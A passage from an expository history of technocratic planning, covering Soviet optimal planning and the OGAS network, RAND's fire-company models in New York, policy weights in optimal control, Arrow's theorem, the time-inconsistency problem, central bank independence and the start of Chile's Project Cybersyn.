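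These jobs suited the method because they had a clear objective and verifiable data. Railway planners could minimize the fuel needed to move a given amount of coal without deciding what the country should value. The disputes began at the level of planning where one ministry's gain was another's loss.

Official interest faded in the 1970s. Gosplan had set up a department for mathematical methods under pressure from above, but in the early 1970s it made the department part of another one. Katsenelinboigen counted ten articles under the mathematical heading in Gosplan's journal in 1972, eight in 1977, two in 1979 and none after that. In the early 1980s Kantorovich complained to the president of the Academy of Sciences that the number of industries making and using such calculations had halved between one five-year plan and the next. Katsenelinboigen concludes that mathematical economics had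 no significant effect on the Soviet economy. He recalls Kantorovich telling him before the book came out that its ideas would win over most economists within five to seven years. Katsenelinboigen had guessed two generations, and by 1986 he thought even that was too optimistic.

### A computer network for the plan

Another group of scientists, who came from cybernetics, thought the plan's main problem was slow and patchy information. Soviet newspapers had denounced cybernetics in the early 1950s as a capitalist pseudoscience while the military quietly built computers. Scientists rehabilitated the subject after Stalin's death, and in 1961 the party's new programme named it as a means of building communism.

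Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer and deputy director of the Defense Ministry's main computer center, was the first to propose a national network. His 1958 brochure, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, called for thousands of linked computer centers across the country. In January 1959 he wrote to Khrushchev urging the government to replace "manual and personal forms of management" with automated ones. Later that year he sent the party leadership a detailed plan, known as the Red Book for the color of its cover, under which civilian planners would share the military's computers. The generals did not want to share them. *Remembering Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov*, a colleague's memoir from the museum, recounts that in 1960 the party expelled him and he lost his post.

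Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in the early 1960s. His version, the All-State Automated System, or OGAS, had three levels. Terminals and small centers at about 20,000 factories and offices would collect data on production, stocks and deliveries and pass it to between 100 and 200 larger centers in major cities, which would connect to a main center in Moscow. An official with the right permissions would be able to look up data from anywhere in the system without waiting for a report to pass through a ministry. Glushkov also hoped to replace cash with electronic payments, but his superiors made him drop this part.

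CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, by the historian Benjamin Peters, stresses that OGAS would have kept decisions in the state plan and used computer models to make them faster. OGAS mainly addressed the collection problem of getting existing facts to the planner. Sensors or automatic delivery records might have caught the potato fraud in Ovruch, but if the same officials had typed their false receipts into a terminal, the receipts would only have reached Moscow sooner. The Politburo would still have set the plan's objective.

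Glushkov estimated that the system would take fifteen years and cost at least 20 billion rubles. He recalled warning the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, that it would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined, because it would affect every branch of the economy. He also forecast that it would earn back several times its cost, though nobody had run a similar system on which to base that forecast.

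In October 1962, four months after Kennedy's speech at Yale, his assistant Arthur Schlesinger warned in a memo that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage". He feared that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be running whole groups of Soviet industries.

### The meeting of October 1, 1970

The fight over OGAS was largely about who would control it. The Central Statistical Administration collected the government's economic data and did not want a rival. Its head was still Starovsky, who had turned down Kantorovich in 1944 and 1954. Glushkov recalled Starovsky saying that Lenin himself had set up the agency and that it already gave the government all the information it needed. The Finance Ministry did not want to pay for a network that might strengthen the statisticians. The Moscow institute that worked on SOFE began as Glushkov's ally, then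 turned to models of individual enterprises.

On October 1, 1970, Glushkov presented his plan to the Politburo. The two men most able to overrule the ministries, Kosygin and the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, were away. By Glushkov's account, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, described a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer turned lights and music on and off to make the hens lay more eggs, and suggested starting with jobs like that. According to Peters, quoted in Danny Reviews' review of his *How Not to Network a Nation*, the Politburo "neither fully rejected nor approved" the project. It let computerization go ahead but did not create an authority that could make the ministries join one system.

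So each ministry built its own computerized management system, and during the 1970s the government spent heavily on systems that could not exchange data with one another. Some regional projects went further. e-flux's *The Great Accelerator* describes a pilot for Glushkov's system in the Donetsk region, where a computing center handled steel production, trolleybus traffic and financial accounts at the regional, city and district levels. But a region could not change what Moscow's ministries told its factories to make.

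### Peters and Gerovitch on why it failed

The two historians who have written most about this episode both blame institutions more than technology. They have good reason to, since Soviet engineers were already building computerized control systems for the military. But the historians draw different lessons from the episode.

Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, compares the Soviet projects with ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, which went online in 1969. The American government subsidized ARPANET and encouraged researchers to collaborate, while Soviet ministries and institutes competed for money and power and nobody could regulate them. "The capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists," Peters writes. He argues that the command economy had too little effective command, at least at its upper levels. He also argues that the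 Soviet projects' failure was not inevitable. For example, if Brezhnev had attended the meeting and backed Glushkov, the ministries might have had to cooperate.

Slava Gerovitch, whose earlier research was the starting point for Peters's book, puts more weight on what the ministries did with the computers they got. He argues in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015) that the government computerized its management without changing who held power. Officials used the machines to protect their positions, and the machines produced more paper. He reports that about 4 billion documents a year circulated in the economy in the early 1970s and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, a jump so large that the two figures may not count the same things. He also reports that a factory manager who wanted to produce an ordinary flat iron had to collect more than 60 signatures.

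Both accounts explain why the network was never built, but they suggest different answers to whether it would have worked. In Peters's view, a state that managed its own agencies better might have completed OGAS. Gerovitch's evidence implies that a completed OGAS would have carried more of the same distorted reports. Gerovitch has the better evidence on this question, because the ministries' systems did operate and did not stop the distortion. That evidence is still indirect, since a shared network would have let officials compare a seller's records with a buyer's, which separate systems could not do. Such comparisons would have exposed some frauds, but not those in which the buyer and seller colluded.

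The comparison with ARPANET also has limits. ARPANET linked research laboratories that wanted to share computers and had no production targets to protect. Under OGAS, factories and ministries would have had to reveal the spare capacity and hidden stocks they relied on to meet their plans. Some of their resistance came from rivalry, but some was a sensible response to the ratchet effect, since revealing these reserves could raise their targets.

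### The plan that nobody ran

The Soviet Union never ran its economy on an optimal plan or tested one nationally. Kantorovich's prices never replaced the official ones, SOFE remained a research programme, and OGAS did not get the authority or the money to operate. Shalizi writes that the dream of optimal planning "never even came close to being implemented". The Soviet collapse is therefore not direct evidence against planning by shadow prices, just as it is not direct evidence against Lange's scheme.

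Defenders of optimal planning can fairly point out that it was never tried, but they also have to explain why a government with absolute power, excellent mathematicians and a declared belief in scientific planning never tried it. One obstacle was the time needed to compute a full plan. A real trial would also have required accurate figures from managers and ministries, and the Politburo would have had to put numbers on its priorities, such as how many apartments it would give up for a tank. The leadership could keep such choices vague as long as ministries settled them by bargaining. In a linear program, they would have appeared in the objective function, where anyone with access to the plan could read them.

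## Systems analysis and optimal control in Western governments

While Kantorovich was arguing with Gosplan, governments in the United States and Western Europe were also hiring mathematicians and economists to make better use of scarce resources. Critics could attack the analysts' work in print and in court, and voters could remove the politicians who employed them. But the analysts still had to find out what their governments wanted, and elected politicians were about as reluctant as the Politburo to put numbers on their priorities.

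### Program budgeting, 1961 to 1971

Robert McNamara left the presidency of Ford in 1961 to run the US Defense Department, where he hired economists from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that grew out of wartime analysis for the Air Force. Until then the armed services had drawn up separate budgets, divided into items such as pay and construction. McNamara's comptroller, Charles Hitch, grouped spending by purpose. Bombers and missile submarines belonged to different services, but both were meant to deter a nuclear attack, so his analysts put them under one heading and compared their costs and effects over several years. This became the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, or PPBS, and in August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered agencies across the federal government to adopt it.

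Like linear programming in the Soviet Union, the method worked best on narrow jobs, such as choosing between a submarine and a bomber, but analysts could not use it to compare either weapon with a school lunch program.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1967), in *PPBS*, saw a further difficulty. "Pure efficiency" means meeting a fixed objective at the lowest cost. But whether an objective is worth having may depend on its cost, and then the analyst changes the objective to suit the budget. Wildavsky called this "mixed efficiency". Suppose a city asks for the cheapest way to make its river clean enough for swimming, and the cheapest plan costs $200 million. Making the river clean enough for boats would cost only $20 million. An analyst who recommends the boating plan has made a political choice for the city. This is a serious problem for the weak version of the technocratic claim,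 in which people set the goal first.

In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), Wildavsky argued that nobody knew how to do program budgeting. Agencies were producing a lot of paperwork that had little effect on budget decisions. The Nixon administration stopped requiring program budgeting of civilian agencies in 1971, though the Pentagon kept a version of it. Radin, in *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field*, traces Washington's policy analysis offices to McNamara's Pentagon, where planners expected such offices to serve top officials.

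### A formula for fire protection

In 1968 New York City and RAND set up a joint institute to study city services. Its best-known project was for the Fire Department, where alarms had risen from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968. Some fire companies (crews with their engine or ladder truck) were going out more than 8,000 times a year, nearly once an hour, according to *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004). Peter Kolesar, who worked on the project, recalls that the analysts slept in firehouses, sat beside the dispatchers and spent months cleaning up punch cards with five years of alarm records that nobody had ever analyzed.

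Kolesar wondered aloud why there was no simple law relating fire protection to the number of companies. Edward Blum, the project's leader, replied that the distance to a fire falls with the square root of the number of companies, because "Distance is the square root of area". If four companies share a district of 16 square miles, each covers four square miles, a square two miles on a side. With 16 companies, each covers a square one mile on a side. So it takes four times as many companies to halve the distance:

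average distance = *k* × √(area ÷ number of companies available)

The constant *k* depends on the street plan and on where the firehouses are. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, checked the law against theory, simulations and measurements. A company at one fire can't answer another alarm, so the formula counts only available companies. To estimate how many companies are busy on average, *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* (1975) multiplies the number of alarms per hour by the total hours that companies spend on each alarm.

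The team also had to convert distances into travel times, but nobody in the department knew how fast fire engines traveled, so the analysts gave crews stopwatches. The firefighters' union resisted, and some of the watches hit firehouse walls or fell off the trucks for no clear reason. According to *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances*, an engine speeds up at first and then cruises, so a trip twice as long takes less than twice the time.

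The department wanted to prevent deaths and damage, but the analysts had no measurements of how the number of fire companies affected either. They knowingly used response time as a stand-in. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) treated the use of such internal measures in place of wider ones as an issue in its own right. In a 1975 article quoted by Thomson (2012), a critic of later closures, the team wrote that it presumed faster responses would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown".

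### Where the formula put the cuts

The choice of stand-in mattered most when the city wanted to close companies. Suppose that two districts cover nine square miles each and *k* is 0.6 (all the figures are invented):

| District | Companies available | Average distance (miles) | Distance after losing one company | Fires a year | Extra miles over all fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 9 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 4,000 | 146 |
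| Suburban | 4 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 500 | 70 |

A planner who wants equal response times would take the company from the crowded district, which would still have the faster service, while one who adds up the extra distance over all fires would take it from the suburb. When five of the crowded district's nine companies are already out, its average distance rises to 0.90 miles, the same as the suburb's, and losing one more company would do as much harm per fire there as in the suburb.

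RAND's method sorted districts by type of hazard and looked for those with faster responses than others of the same type. Thomson points out that the city had put extra companies where there were many fires, which shortened response times there, so a rule that cut companies where responses were fast tended to cut them where fires were common.

The analysts did recognize that they were trading one good against another. Kenneth Rider, a member of the team, built a model with an adjustable number that set the balance between a low citywide average travel time and equality between districts. Managers could compare the plans that different settings produced and pick one. This was the closest the project came to making the value choice explicit, but it still left that choice to the department's managers, and both goals concerned travel time.

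In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others. It also began sending fewer companies to alarms that looked less serious. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (1975), the project's own account, put the savings at more than $5 million a year. The research cost about $500,000 a year, less than running a single fire company.

More closures followed as the city neared bankruptcy. Green and Kolesar count 24 closed locations by 1978 and ten companies permanently disbanded. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, the project's most persistent critics, count 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. The totals differ partly because a company could close at one address and reopen at another. Unions and neighborhoods sued and lost, and Green and Kolesar say the analysis behind the closures helped the city win.

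The analysts had also found a less painful way to save money. The same number of companies was on duty around the clock, though alarms peaked in the evening. The team designed several schedules to match crews to alarms, and the union blocked all of them.

### The critics and the modelers

In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), an extract from their 1998 book, Wallace and Wallace object first to judging the fire department by response time when it could have used deaths, injuries and burned buildings. RAND also measured response time only until a truck reached the alarm box, although getting water onto a fire could take another two to ten minutes, and longer in a crowded tenement than in a house.

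They also criticize the data. RAND timed 2,000 trips by 15 units, but 11 of these units were in Lower Manhattan, and none was an engine. RAND had assumed a speed of 20 miles per hour everywhere before it had those figures. The districts it compared were so large and varied that an average could hide a very dangerous block. And because the method equalized response times by cutting service in the better-served districts, it made some places worse off without improving others.

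Wallace and Wallace's strongest evidence is a memo from 1972 or 1973 in which Edward Ignall, a member of the team, proposed comparing response distances with recorded damage, because nobody knew what a minute of response time was worth. Wallace and Wallace say the memo proves that the staff knew their work was unethical. The memo reads more like an analyst's attempt to check a doubtful assumption, but the city had already closed fire companies, or was about to, when he wrote it.

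RAND eventually published a check of this kind, *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), which used data on 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970. Between 3 and 7 percent were already serious when the department sent out a crew. The share that was serious on arrival rose with distance in nine cases out of ten, typically by about 5 percent for each extra mile in buildings that were not fireproof. If that increase is proportional, an extra mile would raise the number of serious fires per thousand from 50 to 52 or 53. The analysts were therefore right that distance mattered, but its effect on the fire a crew found on arrival was small. The study looked only at the first company to arrive, and a fire can also grow out of control because the second and third are late.

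The modelers had studied the fire records closely and had reasonable answers to some criticisms. Their field experiment found that traffic and time of day had only minor effects on average speed, which makes the bias toward Lower Manhattan less damaging than it sounds. Their 1980 reply, *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, complains that Wallace and Wallace were repeating allegations they had made for more than three years. Green and Kolesar say many other considerations, "some overtly political", went into the closures. But none of this justifies closing fire companies before anyone had tested the stand-in.

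### What caused the fires

The Bronx lost around 100,000 homes to arson and abandonment between 1970 and 1981, about a fifth of its housing. In *The Fires* (2010), the journalist Joe Flood blames the withdrawal of fire protection, which RAND had recommended based on its models. His publisher says the fires displaced more than 600,000 people. *The Fires Next Time*, a review in New Politics, says Flood tells a story of good intentions and overconfidence, and criticizes him for leaving out race.

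Wallace and Wallace allege that the closing of fire companies was closer to deliberate neglect. In January 1970 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, used RAND's alarm data in a memo that treated fires in black neighborhoods as a sign of "social pathology" and recommended a period of "benign neglect" on the subject of race. In 1976 the city's housing chief, Roger Starr, proposed "planned shrinkage", which meant speeding up the loss of people from declining districts so that the city could cut services there. These documents show that influential officials were willing to give up on such neighborhoods, but not that the Fire Department closed companies for that reason in 1972.

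The closures cannot have started the wave of fires, because alarms nearly doubled between 1963 and 1968, when the city was still adding companies. Wallace and Wallace mainly argue that the closures made it much worse. A fire that burns too long ruins a building, nearby landlords stop making repairs, and their buildings burn in turn. *A Stochastic Model of the Propagation of Local Fire Fronts* (Wallace, 1991) showed mathematically how fires could spread from block to block in this way when fire service was inadequate. The mechanism is plausible, but the model does not measure how many fires the closures added.

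Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe's *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood* is a long rebuttal of Flood. She knew the fire chief, John O'Hagan, and defends him throughout, but many of her figures come from the fire department's annual reports. Civilian deaths peaked at 310 in 1970, before the closures, and were 245 in 1975 and 289 in 1976. Building fires rose from roughly 48,000 in 1970 to 56,810 in 1976, then fell to 44,670 in 1978. When the department moved a backup company within the same borough, the move was usually less than a mile.

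The historian Bench Ansfield gives a different explanation in *Born in Flames* (2025). After the riots of the 1960s, a federal program made fire insurance available in poor districts and let landlords insure buildings for far more than they were worth. *The Burning of the Bronx*, a 2026 review in Metropolitics, describes a landlord who bought a Bronx building for $5,000 and insured it against fire for more than 50 times as much. In 1976 he hired a handyman to burn it down with 17 families inside, but the handyman botched the job.

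The best evidence for this account comes from buildings that nobody could profit from burning. Public housing hardly burned, though much of it was newer and more fire-resistant than the tenements around it. But the thousands of apartments that the city took over from landlords for unpaid taxes also had few fires, and the same fire companies protected them.

The timing also fits. Dissent's *The Bronx Still Burns* reports that arson began to decline after 1977, when the city prosecuted more cases, insurers vetted buildings more strictly, and a new state law let local governments deduct unpaid taxes from insurance payouts. In *Fighting Fire*, Ansfield credits tenants' groups with forcing these changes. The law brought the city less than $1 million a year, so it worked mainly as a deterrent.

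Arson was hard to prove, and estimates of its share of fires vary widely. Flood puts it below 7 percent. Ansfield cites 13,752 verified arsons in buildings in 1976, which would be about a quarter of Wolfe's total for that year. A fire chief guessed in 1977 that the true share was between 25 and 40 percent.

The models helped steer fire-service cuts toward crowded, poor districts with many fires, and nobody had first measured how much harm slower responses would do. The closures probably made some fires worse, but the claim that they burned down the Bronx goes well beyond the evidence. Landlord arson explains more of the pattern of fires.

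The fire department kept using the models. On September 11, 2001, when about half of the city's fire companies were at the World Trade Center, a RAND program helped chiefs spread the others across the city. In 2003 Mayor Michael Bloomberg closed six firehouses, supported by an updated version of the firehouse model. By then nobody still understood the old code well enough to make the model weight response times by the number of fires. Thomson found that 21 of the 26 closures carried out in 2003 or proposed in 2011 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

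### Putting weights on unemployment and inflation

Economists were meanwhile trying to optimize national economies. In the 1950s Bill Phillips, a New Zealander who had trained as an electrical engineer, analyzed government spending as a feedback controller. In 1958 he showed that British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Others took this to mean that governments could choose among combinations of unemployment and inflation.

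Suppose that unemployment *u* and inflation *π*, both in percent, must add up to 10, and that the government wants to make this score as small as possible:

score = *u*² + *w* × *π*²

Squaring makes one large problem worse than two moderate ones. The weight *w* says how bad inflation is compared with unemployment.

| Unemployment | Inflation | Score with *w* = 1 | Score with *w* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
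| 2 | 8 | 68 | 260 |
| 5 | 5 | **50** | 125 |
| 8 | 2 | 68 | **80** |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

At the best point, the benefit of slightly lower unemployment equals the harm from the extra inflation, which happens when *u* = *w* × *π*. A weight of 1 gives 5 percent unemployment and 5 percent inflation, and a weight of 4 gives 8 percent unemployment and 2 percent inflation.

The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch proposed interviewing politicians to find the weights they place on different goals. An expert would offer a minister two hypothetical outcomes and adjust them until the minister had no preference between them. Suppose the harm from a policy is measured as the square of the unemployment rate plus *w* times the square of the inflation rate. If the minister is equally happy with 5 percent unemployment and 5 percent inflation as with 7 percent unemployment and 1 percent inflation, then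 25 + 25*w* must equal 49 + *w*, so *w* is 1. A minister with a weight of 4 would let unemployment rise from 5 percent to 11 percent to bring inflation down from 5 percent to 1, a preference few politicians would want voters to see.

In 1959 C. J. van Eijk and J. Sandee of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau published *Quantitative Determination of an Optimum Economic Policy*, which sought a formula for weighing goals such as employment, prices and the balance of payments in the Netherlands. They used imaginary interviews to work out which trade-offs policymakers would accept. That was enough to show that the mathematics worked, but the preferences were the economists' own estimates. Other researchers inferred weights from what governments had done in the past, which assumes that those governments had already chosen the best policy.

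In his Nobel lecture, Frisch described the expert taking the best plan back to the politicians, hearing that it was not what they wanted, and changing the formula until they were satisfied. This is a sensible way to help people think, but it means politicians discover their priorities by looking at plans, much as Wildavsky had argued about budgets.

The British government considered the idea in the 1970s. Jeremy Bray, a Labour member of Parliament with a doctorate in mathematics, pressed the Treasury to open its economic model to outsiders and to use optimal control, the mathematics engineers use to steer rockets. The government appointed a Committee on Policy Optimisation under the economist James Ball. The committee reported in 1978 that the methods were useful for testing economic models and exploring policies, and it encouraged the Treasury to develop them. It did not think they could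 replace judgment, because the models were so uncertain and a government's aims were so hard to write down.

Central banks now use optimal control methods roughly as one guide among several. Janet Yellen presented them that way in 2012 when, as vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, she showed audiences an "optimal control" path for interest rates. The calculation gave equal weight to missing the goals for inflation and unemployment.

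### Three voters and a cycle

An economist who wanted to avoid relying on ministers might ask the voters instead. Suppose that three voters rank three uses for a budget surplus:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Hospitals | Tanks | Tax cut |
| Ben | Tanks | Tax cut | Hospitals |
| Carla | Tax cut | Hospitals | Tanks |

Anna and Carla prefer hospitals to tanks, Anna and Ben prefer tanks to a tax cut, and Ben and Carla prefer a tax cut to hospitals. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, but together they form a cycle. No objective function can reproduce them, because hospitals would have to score higher than tanks, tanks higher than a tax cut, and a tax cut higher than hospitals. If the voters compare two options at a time and drop the loser, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner.

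In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. He showed that no rule for turning people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for society can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work whatever rankings people have. If everyone prefers one option to another, society must too. Society's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no one person's preferences may always prevail.

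Societies can still make decisions, and majority voting works well in some cases. If three voters disagree only about the weight on inflation, and want values of 1, 2 and 4, then 2 beats either of the others. This happens because the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. Voting cycles become possible again when the vote also covers who pays the taxes.

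Arrow's rules also use only rankings, so they ignore how strongly people feel. An optimizer with a reliable way to compare Anna's need for a hospital with Ben's wish for tanks could escape the theorem. But someone would have to choose how to compare them, and Ben might reasonably object to the result.

### Habermas on technocracy as ideology

In his 1968 essay *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that Western governments had taken on the job of keeping the economy stable and increasingly justified themselves by how well they did it. When officials treated political choices as technical, he argued, politics became a matter of preventing breakdowns. Citizens could choose between teams of managers, but they seldom debated how they wanted to live.

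He distinguished technical questions, about how to reach a given goal, from what he called practical questions, about which goals and rules people should live by. Experts can test answers to the first kind, but people can settle the second only by talking to each other as equals. Technocracy becomes an ideology when its supporters present a practical question as a technical one, because this protects whoever benefits from the answer. He thought it harder to criticize than older ideologies because it contains no promised ideal to judge it against.

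The fire closures fit his description in part. Wallace and Wallace say that officials presented the models as too complicated for ordinary citizens, although the hardest operation in them was a square root. Any resident could have discussed whether a crowded district should keep more fire companies than a suburb. But the technical language did not make residents passive, since they objected, organized and sued. The language seems to have helped the city more in court than in the neighborhoods.

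Habermas wanted experts to remain in government. In another essay from the 1960s, he recommended a continuing exchange in which public discussion guides research and people learn from research which of their wishes are feasible. Frisch's repeated visits to the politicians would come close to this if they took place in public.

### When people see the plan coming

In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together in many countries, contrary to the supposed trade-off between them. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had warned in the late 1960s that the trade-off would vanish once people came to expect inflation. Robert Lucas, an economist at the University of Chicago, turned this into a general criticism of economic models in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). A model's equations summarize how people behaved under past policies. But people choose with future policy in mind, so a new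 policy can change the behavior the equations describe, and a planner who treats the equations as fixed will then get the wrong answer. Goodhart had made a similar point about monetary targets a year earlier.

To see how this works, suppose that unemployment and inflation add up to 10 only while people expect no inflation. Unexpected inflation makes labor cheaper, so firms hire more. Once workers expect it, they ask for higher wages and the effect disappears:

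unemployment = 10 − (inflation − expected inflation)

Let *w* be 1, and suppose that each year people expect the previous year's inflation. The government picks the best available combination every time:

| Year | Expected inflation | Inflation chosen | Unemployment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 112.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 153 |
| In the end | 10 | 10 | 10 | 200 |
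| *If it always kept inflation at zero* | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

The government makes the best choice every year, but its score is twice as bad as it would have been if it had kept inflation at zero.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government can't escape this problem just by understanding it. If people foresee what the government will do, they skip the early rounds and expect 10 percent inflation at once. The government could promise zero inflation, but if people believed it, a little inflation would bring unemployment down to 5 percent, and the government would be tempted to break its promise. People know this, so they don't believe the promise. Economists call the problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best today stops being best once others have acted on it.

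They gave a simpler example from outside monetary policy. A government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain may announce that it will never build dams there. But if people build houses there anyway, the government will want to protect them, and because people expect this, they build.

Kydland and Prescott assumed that everyone agreed on the objective and that the government knew the exact effects of its actions, the conditions technocrats usually ask for. The government in their model still failed to get the best result. Optimal control works for rockets because, unlike people, they do not change course in anticipation of the controller's decisions. The Soviet ratchet effect also arose because planners could not commit themselves in advance.

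The theory may explain less of the 1970s inflation than its admirers thought. Oil prices rose sharply, and central banks misjudged how far unemployment could safely fall. A government that cares about its reputation can keep promises it is tempted to break. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, wrote in 1998 that the central bankers he had worked with were not trying to push unemployment below its sustainable level.

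### Central banks with a narrow goal

One remedy is to give the decision to somebody else. Suppose the public puts a weight of 1 on inflation but hands interest rates to an official who puts a weight of 4 on it. People then expect inflation of 2.5 percent and get it, and unemployment is still 10 percent. By the public's own formula, the score is about 106 instead of 200. Kenneth Rogoff published this argument in 1985. It implies, oddly for a democracy, that people can get more of what they want from an official who does not share their priorities, as long as they can't overrule that official every month.

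From 1989 many countries passed laws of this kind. New Zealand's government agreed an inflation target with the head of its central bank and let the bank decide how to meet it. Britain gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997, but the government still sets the inflation target, which has been 2 percent since 2003. The European Central Bank's main goal, set by treaty, is stable prices.

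*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth or unemployment. But countries such as Germany, where the public strongly disliked inflation, may have chosen both low inflation and an independent bank. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that independence lasts only where powerful groups, especially in finance, already oppose inflation.

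Cases of political interference support the same conclusion as the comparison between countries. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 and pressed for lower interest rates while prices were rising. Official inflation reached 85 percent in October 2022. Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, used records of meetings between presidents and Federal Reserve officials to study political pressure on the Fed. He found that this pressure, which was heaviest under Nixon, raised prices for years and did little to increase output.

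Central bank independence does not guarantee good results. In 2022 inflation passed 9 percent in the United States and 10 percent in Britain and the euro area, well above every target. Central banks had been slow to act, although inflation later fell without the deep recession that many economists had forecast. Since central banks justify their power largely by results, errors of this size weaken their claim to it.

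Central bank independence is still the most durable case of elected governments handing power to technical experts, though on much narrower terms than technocrats asked for. The bank has one main instrument and a goal written into law. Anyone can check its results against published statistics, and the legislature can change the goal or take the power back. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should delegate this way only when the public has settled what it wants, officials can measure success, and the agency does not have to make major choices about who gains and loses. Few areas of government meet those conditions, and setting interest rates meets the last one only roughly, since rates affect borrowers and savers differently.

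The arrangement came under severe strain in the United States in 2025. President Donald Trump demanded much lower interest rates, partly to reduce the government's interest payments, which is not a goal Congress gave the Federal Reserve. In August he announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud that she denied. Lower courts let her stay in office while she sued, and the Supreme Court heard the case in January 2026. That month the chair, Jerome Powell, disclosed that the Justice Department had threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony to Congress about building renovations. He called this a pretext for pressuring the Federal Reserve over interest rates, and the heads of several foreign central banks publicly supported him.

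The president's critics said he was sacrificing stable prices for short-term gain, much as Kydland and Prescott's theory would predict. His supporters replied that officials with so much power should answer to someone voters had elected. The supporters' argument is harder to dismiss under American law than it would be in Britain. In 1977 Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, along with moderate long-term interest rates, but did not say how to weigh them. The twelve people who vote on interest rates therefore choose the weight *w*, and a president who can replace them at will can change it without asking Congress.

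## Project Cybersyn in Chile, 1971 to 1973

Salvador Allende won Chile's presidency in 1970 by 1.3 percentage points and set out to make the country socialist under its existing constitution. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over more than 150 companies, including 12 of the 20 largest. Workers sometimes seized factories against Allende's wishes, and fewer than a quarter of the firms that the state expropriated in his first year were on its list of companies to take over.

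The government appointed a manager, called an interventor, to run each company. It divided these posts equally among the parties in its coalition, regardless of how much talent each party had, and workers sometimes refused to take orders from a manager who belonged to a party other than their own. CORFO, the state development agency, had to oversee all these companies with economic statistics that took about six months to collect.

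Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post at CORFO. As a student he had worked for the Chilean team of a consulting firm run by Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who had begun applying cybernetics while working in the steel industry. In July 1971 Flores wrote to Beer for advice, and Beer replied that he would give up any of his retainer contracts to take part. Beer charged $500 a day and made 11 visits of about two weeks each, starting that November. The project became Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy". *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) describes it as an early computer network for regulating the nationalized companies and managing Chile's move from capitalism to socialism.

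### Requisite variety

Beer took one of his main ideas from the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby. Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of states a system can be in, and his law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs at least as much variety as the system it controls. *Guiding the Self-Organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* gives the example of a factory robot that must be able to tell seven types of box apart and handle each one correctly.

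Espejo (2022), in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*, states the law as a formula. Raúl Espejo was the project's operations director in Chile. In plain words, his formula is:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Suppose that 60 different problems can occur at a cotton mill, and that an official in Santiago has 5 remedies, none of which produces the same result for two different problems. Each remedy can then restore normal output after at most one of the problems, so the official can fix at most 5 of the 60. Any other result can also follow from at most 5 problems, so the 60 problems must lead to at least 60 ÷ 5 = 12 different results. To restore normal output every time, the official would need 60 remedies.

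The official can learn more remedies or arrange for fewer troubles to reach him. Beer relied mainly on the second approach. If the mill's own staff handle 55 of the troubles, five remedies may be enough for the rest. Relying on the staff in this way is close to Hayek's argument about local knowledge, but Beer thought a state could own the factories and still leave their staff free to use what they knew.

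The law of requisite variety sets a minimum and does not identify the right remedy or the outcome to aim for. A government can also satisfy it by force, because people who may not strike or change jobs are more predictable. Espejo acknowledges this and says that the Soviet system reduced variety by coercion.

### Five levels of management

Beer's other main idea was the viable system model, which he based on the human nervous system. He believed that every organization able to survive had the same five levels, and the team applied them to Chile as follows:

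| Level | Job | In one company | In CORFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do the work | Individual plants | Committees for each industry, such as textiles |
| 2 | Pass information around | Production figures sent between plants and upward | Telex network and computer center |
| 3 | Run current operations | Director of operations | General management |
| 4 | Look ahead | Development office | Operations room and economic model |
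| 5 | Set the direction | The interventor | Senior management |

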